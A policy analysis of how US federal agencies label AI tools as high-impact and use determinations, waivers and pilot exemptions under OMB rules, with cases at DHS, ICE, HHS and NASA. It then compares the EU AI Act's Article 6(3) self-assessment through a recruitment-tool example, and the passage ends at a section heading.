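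The share fell by about four percentage points, but more than a third of the fall comes from NASA. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, only one of them high-impact. NASA spokeswoman Jennifer Dooren told FedScoop that the agency had not greatly changed its use of AI but had begun to report research projects it used to leave out. Without NASA, the share falls from 16.6% to 13.9%.

The Justice Department also contributed to the fall, listing ten fewer uses in the risky category in 2025 than in 2024 even though its total rose by 74. The department had said in its *AI Inventory* (2025) that it would keep reassessing its labels as uses and policies changed.

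Brookings matched entries by agency and name to see how agencies treated the same tools in both years. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. For more than half of those 32, agencies said the output was not a principal basis for a decision. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department, including some that help FBI field offices triage threats. Eight other uses gained the label, including tools for medical billing and diagnosis.

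Most of the tools that Brookings could trace kept their label when the rules changed. Brookings could not match about 140 of the 351 flagged uses, because agencies had renamed or dropped them or had not used consistent identifiers.

### Homeland Security's reasons

The pattern at DHS goes back to Hysen's 27 determinations in 2024. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025) describes them as downgrades that cut the department's share of risky AI from 33% to 20%. "Downgrade" is a little unfair, since OMB had told agencies to start from the presumption and then examine each case.

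Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* disputed how Hysen examined them, objecting that DHS seemed to treat a tool as harmless whenever a person reviewed its output. Its example was the border surveillance towers, which Hysen had excluded partly because agents review every alert. The article argued that the towers are meant to start a chain of events that ends with agents detaining people.

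Hysen nevertheless ordered Customs and Border Protection (CBP) to apply OMB's minimum practices to the towers by February 2025 because of the public interest in them, so he does not appear to have used that determination to avoid work.

DHS has since changed its reason for excluding the towers. It now says the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect", as quoted in Froude (2026), *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*. Froude, an analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward, responds that agents can't watch the entire border, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. The new reason is weaker than Hysen's because it only describes what an alert contains. OMB's test depends on what agents do with an alert, which Hysen at least addressed.

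#### ELITE and the Hurricane Score

The most disputed determination concerns ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used since June 2025. Its language models extract addresses from documents such as rap sheets and warrants, and officers use the addresses to find people for enforcement. In its inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, DHS argues that the outputs are "limited to normalized address data", that officers check them before acting, and that enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation.

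Elsewhere in the same entry, DHS describes the outputs as "enriched leads". Officers decide which leads are actionable and share those across offices to coordinate operations. A wrong address can send officers to a stranger's home.

Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* reports that ICE uses ELITE to identify targets and direct enforcement, and that the tool relies on "confidence scores". The inventory entry does not mention scores. Both accounts could be accurate if DHS classified only the step in which a language model reads addresses, and the scores come from another part of the software. The determination would then cover only that step, and the public would still not know how DHS classifies the whole tool that officers use.

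DHS treated an earlier ICE tool, the Hurricane Score, differently. The score estimated how likely a person released from immigration detention was to stop complying with monitoring. ICE told officers to treat it as one of many inputs, much as it now describes ELITE's addresses. Hysen still classified the tool as rights-impacting because the score was one of the factors that informed officers' decisions.

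The review that followed found that ICE had not sufficiently tested the algorithm for bias. Hysen's team then ran tests with ICE and reported no meaningful difference in accuracy by age, gender or nation of origin. If Hysen had accepted the argument that DHS now makes for ELITE, the department would not have had to do that review and might not have noticed the gap in testing.

#### The July 2026 update

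DHS posted a revised inventory in July 2026 that changed several labels. It downgraded the Consular Consolidated Database, the visa-screening tool described earlier, on the grounds that the tool works as an advanced search function. That is a plausible description of a records search, but less so of facial recognition, because a match between an applicant's face and a record under another name gives an officer a strong reason to refuse the visa. DHS would need to explain what officers do after a match.

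CBP's Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity tool lost the label without a stated reason. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) told FedScoop that CBP had done the work on safeguards and "then deleted the evidence of it". The answers about safeguards may have been deleted partly for clerical reasons, since OMB does not ask for them once a tool has lost the label. The missing reason is harder to excuse because OMB requires agencies to publish one.

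DHS upgraded only one tool, Answer Engine, which the Transportation Security Administration uses for screening. DHS gave no reason for this change either, though it described the tool's safeguards. Bowman took the upgrade as a sign that reclassification can work, but criticised DHS for marking the appeal process "not applicable" even though a screening error could stop someone from travelling.

### Health and Human Services and NASA

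HHS reported 447 AI uses in 2025, more than any other agency, and labelled two of them high-impact. Both check people's identity and were still in development. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), 59% of uses are high-impact. The VA runs a large hospital system, while HHS mostly funds, regulates and studies health care, which explains some of the gap. But Brookings counted 89 health and medical uses at HHS, and OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact covers AI for diagnosis and treatment.

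HHS flagged four AI uses in 2024, and none of them is labeled high-impact now. One involved "notices of concern", which report possible dangers to migrant children after they have left the department's care. HHS received hundreds of these notices a day and had a backlog, and in 2024 it said the AI would recommend which ones staff should handle first. In the 2025 inventory, HHS has a very similar entry under a new title, but there it says only that the AI extracts data and checks that forms are complete. HHS determined that this use is not high-impact.

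If HHS removed the ranking function, the new label is reasonable, because a tool that copies details from a form into a table has much less influence than one that determines which child's case staff read first. But if the AI still ranks the notices and HHS just stopped mentioning it, the determination rests on an incomplete description. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions about its inventory, and Quinn Anex-Ries, also of CDT, complained that its justifications were only two sentences long.

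NASA did answer questions about its low count. Dooren said most of its AI is still in research because the safety standards for human spaceflight are so strict. NASA had identified three uses as potentially high-impact but found after assessment that they did not meet the criteria. She added that every use on the list had completed an impact assessment, which is more than OMB requires. This is a better explanation than HHS has offered, since a research project usually affects nobody outside the agency. But readers can't check whether it applies to the three uses without knowing what they were.

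### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. Before then, the new rules had required little of agencies that labeled their AI high-impact. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done.

The VA, which had the most work to do, reported safeguards for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not comply. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, although its inventory showed that monitoring was unfinished and no independent review had taken place.

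The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from both of its deployed high-impact uses, the Copilot products at Oak Ridge. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same for an AI system that manages records, while its one deployed high-impact use still did not meet all the requirements. Because both agencies changed these entries to plain "not high-impact", the changes would not add to the 110 determinations.

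DHS, HHS, Justice, Transportation and Commerce had posted no update when FedScoop published its survey. DHS had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but OMB had given agencies a year's notice. In its July update, DHS filled in most of the missing safeguard answers. For example, ICE reported that it now had sufficient monitoring for its face-matching app, Mobile Fortify, though according to EconoTimes, ICE gave no results. Anex-Ries asked what had happened with such tools between April and July, when OMB's rules required agencies to switch off any that did not comply.

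ICE also moved its licence plate reader, which had been operational since September 2025, from deployed back to pilot, a stage at which OMB exempts some uses from the safeguards. ICE gave no reason and deleted all the tool's answers about safeguards, which had read "in progress". In the same update, it retired the Hurricane Score and an AI tool for screening résumés.

The published record of compliance was poor across the government that spring. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. AI Analytics found an established appeal process for only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses, although agencies did not have to answer for many of the others, which were not yet deployed. *AI in Action* reported that, as of December 2024, agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the uses they had flagged at that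 time. A blank answer does not prove that an agency skipped the work. Friedler, who worked on the 2024 rules, told FedScoop that the VA might still be taking the same care but choosing to publish less about it.

### Over-caution or avoidance?

The innocent explanation for these changes is that agencies were too cautious at first and later corrected themselves. Oak Ridge's Copilot is a good example, because an office assistant that drafts emails has little in common with software that identifies suspects, and OMB's guidance treats drafting and summarising as routine. The Office of Personnel Management has complained of similar over-caution in hiring.

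This explanation only works for tools that once had the high-impact label. DHS listed ELITE as "determined not" when it first appeared in the inventory in January 2026. For such tools, the only innocent explanation is that OMB's list is too broad. That was convincing for the 2024 photo check on work permits, but it is much less convincing for ELITE or the surveillance towers, whose outputs help determine where officers go and whom they meet.

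Agencies may also be confused about which tools count as high-impact. Friedler told FedScoop that the "principal basis" wording could puzzle some officials while giving others a loophole. The VA labels a voice bot for its call centres high-impact, according to GovExec. But Sanders and Schneier (2026) report in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* that the VA has not given that label to a planned tool that would listen to calls to the veterans' crisis line and assess callers' suicide risk. Confusion seems to explain these decisions better than avoidance or caution, since an agency trying to avoid safeguards would hardly apply them to the voice bot, and a cautious one would surely apply them to the crisis line tool.

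Several of the changes came just as the safeguards fell due. Agencies may have made them to avoid the safeguards, or the deadline may have led officials to re-examine labels they had chosen quickly. Downgrades outnumber upgrades, but this is weak evidence of avoidance because the same pattern would appear if agencies had begun too cautiously.

Knowing how complete the safeguards were when each agency changed a label would help distinguish avoidance from correction. If agencies mostly reclassified tools with unfinished safeguards, that would suggest avoidance, whereas corrections should affect tools with finished and unfinished safeguards alike. The few public cases are mixed. ICE had finished none of the safeguards for its licence plate reader when it moved the tool back to pilot. CBP had already filled in the answers for its mobile identity tool, so it had less to gain by dropping the label,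 though it did escape continuing duties such as monitoring.

Another test would be to compare agencies that use the same product. GovExec found 102 uses of some version of Copilot across the government. If other agencies had called similar uses low-risk from the start, the Energy Department's change would look like a correction.

Records of how staff use a tool would be even more informative. For ELITE, ICE could report how often officers reject an address after checking it, and how often they go to one based only on the AI's output. For the towers, CBP could report how many patrols begin with an alert. High rejection rates would support the claim that officers judge independently, but low rates could mean either that the AI is accurate or that officers rarely question it, so both agencies would also need to check a sample of outputs for errors.

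Some of the evidence should already exist in the documentation officials send their CAIO. An outside reviewer could take a sample of the 110 files, add some tools that kept the high-impact label, and classify them all without knowing what the agency had decided. GAO would be an obvious candidate. It reviewed DHS's inventory in February 2026, but according to EconoTimes, its finding was about whether the required information was present.

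## Why do US agencies report so few waivers?

US agencies listed 110 determinations in their 2025 inventories but have reported almost no waivers. FedScoop went through the updated inventories in April 2026 and described only one waiver in use, at the Department of Energy. A waiver takes more work than a determination and benefits the agency less. Some agencies have also left safeguards unfinished without reporting a waiver, and it is not clear that they faced any consequences.

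### What a waiver requires

Under Vought's memo, a Chief AI Officer (CAIO) can waive a safeguard if it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or if it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Expense and delay alone are not grounds for a waiver. A CAIO who wants to skip a test because it would take six months has to show that the wait would impede critical operations. The memo does not define "unacceptable" or "critical".

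Before granting a waiver, the CAIO must assess the risks of the particular system in its setting, so a single decision can't excuse all of an agency's chatbots from having an appeal process. Other officials advise on the decision, but the CAIO may not delegate it to them. Within 30 days of granting a waiver, the CAIO must tell OMB what it covers and send the justification and evidence. The agency must also publish a summary. The CAIO must certify every year that the waiver is still valid, and reassess it sooner if the conditions in which the agency uses the AI change significantly.

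Vought's wording lets a CAIO waive "requirements in this section", which include the duty to publish waivers, so a CAIO who read it very literally could waive that duty too. But OMB's later reporting guidance describes waivers as covering only the minimum practices. It also requires the Department of Defense to publish summaries of its waivers, even though the department does not have to publish an inventory.

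A separate exemption for pilots covers all the minimum practices at once. The CAIO must certify the pilot and keep a central record of the certification, and the pilot must be "of limited scale and duration". Where possible, people should be able to opt in and out, and the agency should still apply the minimum practices where practicable. But the CAIO does not have to show that following a practice would do any harm, and the memo does not require the agency to report the certification to OMB or publish it.

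The memo also sets no maximum length for a pilot. In January 2026, the Coast Guard still listed FLIR 280 HD, a high-impact tool for spotting people in distress in the water, as a pilot. According to FedScoop, the tool had been operational since September 2024. AI Analytics counted 440 pilots in the 2025 inventories, though most are probably not high-impact and so would not need the exemption.

### What the agencies' plans show

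Agencies had until the end of September 2025 to publish plans for following the memo. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* covered 20 of these compliance plans. Seventeen addressed waivers, although the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote only that it "plans to develop a process". No agency reported granting one. Two of the three agencies that didn't mention waivers, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, said they had no high-impact AI, so they had nothing to waive.

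Most of the plans do not rule out waivers either. FedScoop found four agencies that said they had identified no use that needed a waiver: the Department of Labor, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the Export-Import Bank and the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency. The General Services Administration (GSA) said it had issued none. The others described or promised a procedure without saying whether anyone had used it. VA OIG's *Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), a web page from the VA's inspector general, whose office publishes its own AI documents, clearly states that the office had no determinations or waivers as of November 2025.

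Agencies reported few waivers partly because they wrote these plans about six months before the April 2026 deadline for the minimum practices. An agency with an unfinished safeguard did not yet need a waiver. The plans are more useful for showing how each agency would handle a waiver request.

GSA's procedure is stricter than OMB's. According to GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2025), the CAIO and a board of senior executives must both approve a waiver request. The board includes the chief privacy officer, the general counsel and the head of the civil rights office. GSA uses OMB's two grounds for waivers and has added no other criteria.

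The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) also uses a board, chaired by its director, with the CAIO as vice-chair. This is probably allowed, because Vought says only that the CAIO may not delegate the decision "down", and the board ranks above the CAIO. OPM's grounds for a waiver are more doubtful, because its *Office of Personnel Management AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) mentions neither of OMB's two grounds. Under the plan, an office may apply when it "cannot meet" a safeguard, and its justification should include "technical or operational constraints". The office should also give a timeline for full compliance where one applies, which makes the waiver look more like an extension. Many such requests would fail OMB's test, because an office that can't finish a safeguard on time hasn't thereby shown that the safeguard would do harm.

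FedScoop reports that under the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) plan, the chief AI officer decides on waivers after consulting the senior AI official of the component that runs the tool. DHS promised to re-evaluate waivers every year and to record waived safeguards in its inventory.

The Department of Transportation's *DOT Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) puts more emphasis on records. It describes a single system that holds the department's determinations, the justification for each waiver and the plans for reducing risk. A committee of experts in safety, security, privacy and civil rights approves every AI tool before operational use, so people outside the programme can notice a missing safeguard.

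In 2026 the Department of Transportation also adopted an AI policy with its own waiver. A component can ask to be excused from the policy for "a compelling business reason" if it states how long the waiver should last and sets milestones for complying. The department's chief data and AI officer must answer in writing and justify a refusal, but the policy does not require reasons for an approval. This waiver covers only the department's own policy, and OMB's narrower test still applies to the minimum practices.

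### The waiver at Los Alamos

The one waiver that FedScoop described is for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, part of the Department of Energy, that searches documents for lessons learned. In the inventory field on independent review, the department wrote, "Agency CAIO has waived this minimum practice and reported such waiver to OMB." But the department also labelled the tool not high-impact, which meant it needed neither an independent review nor a waiver.

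It may be a clerical mistake. OMB's form makes this a multiple-choice question, and the sentence reads like one of the preset answers, so someone may have picked the wrong one. Or the department may have granted the waiver while it considered the tool high-impact and then changed the label, as it did with the Copilot products at Oak Ridge.

If the waiver is real, its justification is hard to guess, because having a colleague check the impact assessment seems unlikely to make a document search more dangerous or stop critical work at a laboratory.

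FedScoop's account of the July 2026 DHS inventory describes tools that the department relabelled, retired or deleted, but mentions no waivers. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expects waivers to become more common as agencies refine their procedures. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that waivers "could give an indication about how risk management implementation is really going".

### The price of each exit

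Suppose a federal disaster agency has a model that estimates damage to houses from aerial photographs, and staff use the estimates to decide which families receive emergency cash. OMB's list covers decisions about critical benefits, so the tool is presumed high-impact. The agency has finished every safeguard except the independent review when a hurricane hits. Waivers exist for emergencies much like this one. The tool's manager could also consider a determination, or call the programme a pilot.

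| | Determination | Waiver | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency must show | The estimate is not a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | The review would raise overall risk or block critical operations | The programme is limited in scale and duration |
| Who decides | An "appropriate" official | The CAIO | The CAIO |
| Safeguards removed | All | The independent review | All, though the agency should apply them where practicable |
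| Report to OMB | On request, though a table in the memo lists a yearly report | Within 30 days, with evidence | None specified |
| Public summary | Required, but OMB has issued no instructions | Required | None specified |
| Renewal | None | Yearly | None specified |

A manager who could use either a determination or a waiver would find the determination much more attractive. It requires only one written note and a published summary, and it frees the agency from the review, from monitoring the model and from offering an appeal, which a family would need if the model wrongly classified their flooded house as dry. For a waiver, the manager has to persuade the CAIO, who must produce a risk assessment and report to OMB, and the agency is excused from only one step.

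The manager cannot always choose between a determination and a waiver. If staff simply pay the families whose houses the model ranks as worst damaged, its output is plainly a principal basis for the decision, and a determination would be wrong. If staff also look at the photographs themselves, the manager can argue that the output is not a principal basis. The difference in burden therefore matters most in unclear cases, and there are probably many of those because OMB has never defined "principal basis".

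The 2024 rules allow a rough test of whether paperwork explains the low number of waivers. Under the earlier memo, a determination took almost as much work as a waiver does now, yet DHS made 27 determinations and granted no waivers that year. That suggests paperwork is not the main reason, at least at DHS. However, a determination also gave an agency more relief than a waiver, because it removed every duty, and some DHS tools, such as the photo check for work permits, clearly qualified for one. These decisions also come from one department under one CAIO, so they can't show why the rest of the government reports so few waivers.

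Publicity also discourages waivers. In a waiver summary, the disaster agency would have to tell the public that it considers the tool high-impact and is running it without one of the required safeguards. Most press offices would rather publish a determination summary, in which the agency would say that the tool does not meet the definition of high-impact.

### Do agencies need waivers?

An agency that follows all the minimum practices, as the VA said it did, doesn't need a waiver. FedScoop found only one high-impact use at the Department of Labor, a tool that removes personal information from records, and the department said it had put every required safeguard in place.

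Full compliance can't explain the other cases. In April 2026 the Department of State had two high-impact uses with no information about an appeal process, and NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency also had unfinished safeguards. After the deadline, an agency using a high-impact tool without a required safeguard was supposed to obtain a waiver or switch the tool off, unless it was a valid pilot. FedScoop reported no waivers at any of the three agencies. NASA had not completed an independent review, the same safeguard that the Department of Energy recorded as waived.

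Barron and Rakoff distinguish between waiving a rule and not enforcing it. An official needs the protection of a waiver only if somebody might enforce the rule. OMB's memo gives the public no right to do so, and FedScoop's survey describes no action by OMB against agencies that missed the deadline. An official with an unfinished safeguard could therefore mark it "in progress" and wait, whereas a waiver request would draw OMB's attention to the gap.

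The safeguards themselves also leave room for exceptions. Vought requires a fail-safe "when practicable" and an appeal "when appropriate". Under his memo, for example, an agency need not require human approval for an automatic safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm, because waiting would be dangerous, though it must still decide what oversight is suitable. This seems like a good case for a waiver on the ground that a safeguard would increase risk, but the agency does not need one. DHS may have relied on similar flexibility when it marked the appeal process "not applicable" for Answer Engine, the airport screening tool, though it is much less clear why an appeal would be inappropriate there.

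Agencies may also have granted waivers without reporting them. FedScoop could find neither a compliance plan nor an AI strategy for nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies, and NASA and the Department of Justice mentioned the government shutdown when asked. FedScoop also found that DHS's Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had been using an AI translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, while its January 2026 inventory still listed the tool as not yet deployed. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards of transparency.

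Agencies probably aren't hiding many waivers. An agency willing to break the publication rule could just as easily skip the safeguard without a waiver and avoid the risk assessment that a waiver requires, although a careful official might want one on file in case an auditor asked. OMB could largely settle the question by publishing a count of the waiver forms it has received, and CAIOs could confirm any counts of zero.

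### The wider waiver at Homeland Security

DHS also has the broader waiver in its September 2026 directive, which applies even to prohibited uses of AI. One prohibited use is improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals", as Wilkinson quotes it.

The waiver must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy". OMB's memo is government-wide policy, so the CAIO can't use the directive to drop one of OMB's safeguards without meeting OMB's test. Some of the directive's prohibitions also repeat duties that exist elsewhere. According to CDO Magazine, the last item on the 2025 version's list was any other use that applicable laws and policies prohibit. Waiving that item could not make an illegal use legal. The CAIO can therefore mainly waive rules that DHS has set for itself beyond what the law requires. The ban on large-scale surveillance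 is probably one of these, at least in part.

The restriction is weaker for intelligence work and national security systems. CDO Magazine noted that the 2025 directive applied to both, and Wilkinson found the new version mostly similar in scope. OMB's minimum practices cover neither, so a CAIO would not have to meet OMB's test to waive the directive for them, though other national security policies might still prevent the waiver.

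Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Wilkinson that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." He objected that waivers have no independent review or expiry date, and that the CAIO need not notify Congress or the public. If he is right, DHS can lift a ban on a type of surveillance with less disclosure than OMB requires for skipping a single test. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubted that the "consistent with law" condition would help much, since any competent CAIO could write a justification that explains away a conflict with other policies. The CAIO may also have an interest in the result. According to FedScoop, DHS's 2025 compliance plan gave the role to its chief information officer, who runs the department's technology.

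The new directive also reduces the role of the chief privacy officer. The officer used to have to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, but now has to ensure only that it "complies" with existing ones.

The waiver clause has some merit. DHS wrote most of these prohibitions and could repeal them, whereas a waiver for one project would leave the ban in place for everything else. Barron and Rakoff's defence of waivers also applies, because officials may be more willing to write a strict prohibition if they know they can make an exception. But a repeal would be visible in the text of the directive and would probably need a more senior official's approval. The under secretary for management signed the 2025 version, FedScoop reported.

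DHS has not publicly answered these objections. ICE did give Wilkinson a statement about a related $125 million contract, under which Thomson Reuters Special Services would provide services that could monitor a million people and flag possible crimes before they happen. A spokesperson said ICE would check whether any AI used under the contract was consistent with the directive, but did not say what would happen if the CAIO waived the relevant part of it. If Bowman has read the directive correctly, DHS would not have to tell anyone outside the department about such a waiver.

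## How does a company decide that its system is not high-risk under the EU AI Act?

A company can decide for itself that its AI system is not high-risk, even if the system has a use listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act. Under Article 6(3), the company has to show that the system does only a minor task, such as filing documents, and that it does not profile people. The company must document this assessment and register the system, but it needs no approval. The exemption is narrower than its US counterpart. Software that ranks job applicants stays high-risk in the EU even if recruiters can overrule it, whereas the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) thinks such software is usually not high-impact.

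### Who decides, and about what

Annex III lists specific uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. In employment, for instance, these include recruiting people, deciding on promotions and dismissals, and monitoring workers' performance. Unlike the US list, Annex III is exhaustive, so other uses aren't covered until the European Commission, the EU's executive, adds them.

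The provider assesses whether its system is high-risk. The marked-up law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that providers include both sellers and organisations that develop a system for their own use, such as an employer that builds its own hiring software. An employer that buys the software is a "deployer" and starts from the seller's classification. US agencies, by contrast, classify the tools they use, including the ones they buy.

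A seller has to classify its system before the first sale, when it can't yet observe how customers use it. The classification therefore depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the seller describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The seller can avoid Annex III altogether by describing a purpose that is not on the list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit this tactic. For example, ruling out hiring in the terms of service would not help a company whose sales material promotes the system for hiring.

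The Act required the Commission to publish the guidelines, with practical examples, by February 2, 2026, but the latest text is a draft released on May 19. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission extended the comment period from June 23 to July 23 and has said it will adopt the final version by the end of the year. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from them.

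The delay matters less because the EU has also postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, so no company has yet needed the exemption to avoid them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives these dates in a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

### The general test and the four conditions

Under the general test in Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The law limits this exemption to four situations. The examples in this table come from the European Commission's draft.

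| Condition | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The system performs a narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents into fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Labelling the documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| (b) It improves the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished piece of work | Replacing a person's plan with a substantially different one |
| (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Checking completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
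| (d) It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits case | Recommending how to decide that case |

A system needs to meet only one condition. According to the Commission, a provider whose system meets one does not have to assess its risks separately under the general test, even though "certain risks might remain". But the Commission also says that providers must interpret the conditions narrowly and in light of the general test, so a system that materially influences decisions should not meet any of them. In practice, a careful provider will check the system against both the conditions and the general test.

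A harmless system that meets none of the four conditions stays high-risk. The Commission could later exempt such systems by adding or changing conditions, which it can do without a full new law.

Condition (a), on narrow procedural tasks, overlaps with condition (d), on preparatory tasks. Under both, the system may organise information but not judge it. A preparatory task comes before anyone starts to assess a case, while a narrow procedural task can also take place during the assessment. The Act's preamble lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a procedural task, and indexing and searching as examples of preparatory work.

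Condition (b) is more puzzling. The Commission accepts software that flags errors in finished work, but it also writes that an improvement should not change anyone's rights or their legal or economic position. Suppose the software spots an arithmetic mistake that led a clerk to refuse someone a housing benefit. Correcting it would change the applicant's position, which is the reason for having the software. The provider could reply that the software only points out the error and the clerk corrects it. That seems sensible, but the Commission doesn't address it.

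Condition (c) allows a system more influence than the other three do. Software can compare a finished decision with earlier ones, and a person can change the decision as a result, but only after properly reconsidering the case, including the evidence behind the first decision. The software must not work out its own criteria from past decisions and use them to propose a new result. The preamble's example is a system that looks for anomalies in how a teacher grades.

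#### Profiling and human review

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any prediction or judgement.

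The rule protects everyone the system evaluates, including people who are not the subject of the decision. The European Commission gives the example of software that checks a company's hiring decisions for departures from past practice and, in doing so, evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The software could meet condition (c), but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

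Providers also can't obtain the exemption just by adding a human reviewer. How people use a system can help show that its task is only procedural or preparatory. But human oversight is already a duty for high-risk systems, so it would be odd if a provider could avoid all the duties by fulfilling that one. US agencies have had more success with a similar argument about officers who check the AI's output.

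Lawyers who advise companies have noted that the draft guidelines are strict. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* tells employers that the exemption "offers limited relief", and Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that it could be narrower than many providers expect.

### A recruitment tool in three versions

Suppose a software company sells a recruitment tool to employers and adds a function every year. The first version sorts the contents of CVs into fields. The second also flags missing documents, and the third ranks the candidates. For each version, the company has to ask whether the use is on the list, whether the tool meets one of the four conditions, and whether it profiles anyone.

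#### Sorting CVs into fields

In the first version, an AI model reads each CV and copies the applicant's education, previous employers and languages into a database that recruiters can search. Annex III covers AI for recruitment, including analysing and filtering applications, so the company should start by presuming that the tool is high-risk.

The tool probably qualifies for the exemption. The European Commission gives almost the same example, a system that organises information from CVs in a searchable internal database, and considers it exempt because it has no material impact on who gets the job. The tool also doesn't profile anyone if it only copies what applicants wrote. The answer could change if the model began to infer things, for example by labelling an applicant "senior" based on their job titles.

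The Commission is less clear about which condition applies. It calls the CV database a narrow procedural task, which is condition (a), but cites condition (d). This is probably a drafting error, and either condition would be enough, but the company has to name one in its assessment. The Commission's *AI Act* web page also gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of high-risk AI. The page presumably means software that ranks candidates, but a small company could easily think it means a database like this one.

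The search function is harder to classify. Suppose a recruiter searches 300 applications for people with five years of accounting experience and fluent German, and the tool returns twelve names. In its draft, the Commission exempts a searchable CV database but treats a tool as high-risk if it finds profiles that match recruiters' criteria and generates a shortlist. The second tool also searches social media and job boards, but a list of twelve matching names from a company's own database is a shortlist too.

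The company's best argument would be that an ordinary database filter produces the list and the AI only fills in the fields. That argument fails if a language model selects the matching CVs or ranks them by closeness. Even with an ordinary filter, an applicant whose CV the model misread would drop out of the results, and the recruiter might never know. The Commission does not discuss such errors in its example.

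#### Flagging missing documents

The second version checks whether each application includes the required documents. If a degree certificate is missing, the tool alerts the recruiter, who asks the applicant to send it. The Commission says flagging incomplete forms so that applicants can correct them could count as a narrow procedural task. It also exempts a tool that checks a lawyer's bar membership against an official register, returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and leaves staff to follow up any problems.

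The exemption is doubtful if the tool's intended purpose is to reject incomplete applications. The flag would then determine who reaches the next stage, and the Commission treats analysis with that effect as filtering. The software could be identical in both cases. The difference is what the employer does after the alert, which the company selling the tool does not control.

If the company instructs recruiters to contact flagged applicants, it can reasonably claim the exemption. An employer that rejects every flagged applicant anyway may be changing the tool's intended purpose. Under the Act, a customer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. But the employer could argue that it is only misusing the tool, since the Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The European Commission is preparing separate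 guidelines on when a customer becomes a provider, which may settle the question.

The content of the flag matters too. "No certificate attached" is a fact about the file, but "Not enough evidence of relevant experience" is an evaluation of the candidate, because the model has to judge the application against the job description.

#### Ranking candidates

The third version scores each application against the job description and shows recruiters the best matches first. This tool is high-risk on more than one ground. Ranking is not a narrow procedural task, the tool has no completed human work to improve, and it assesses live applications rather than past decisions. Its task is not preparatory, because it evaluates each candidate. It also almost certainly profiles people, since it uses personal data to predict how well they would do the job.

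The European Commission discusses a very similar tool that produces a "top 5" and labels such as "high fit". The Commission finds it high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its scores are "a primary input for decision-making". This is close to the US phrase "principal basis", but OPM and the Commission reach nearly opposite conclusions about ranking. OPM looks for a human justification that could stand without the AI, while the Commission considers how much the ranking affects who advances.

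The exemption therefore ends roughly where a tool goes from reporting what an application contains to assessing how good it is. Summaries fall somewhere in between. The Commission suggests that displaying an applicant's "unaltered employment history" involves no evaluation, but shortening a ten-page CV to five lines requires selecting what a recruiter should notice. If the summary also states whether the applicant seems to qualify, as OPM's example did, the tool is high-risk under the draft.

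The decision is difficult partly because the Act doesn't define "materially influencing". Its preamble explains the phrase as having an impact on the substance of a decision and thereby on its outcome, which does not help much with borderline cases. The Commission also uses other terms, saying that AI evaluates candidates if it "appreciably influences" the decision and describing high-risk tools as those that "meaningfully" affect recruitment. It doesn't explain whether an influence can be appreciable without being material.

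#### What happens to the older functions

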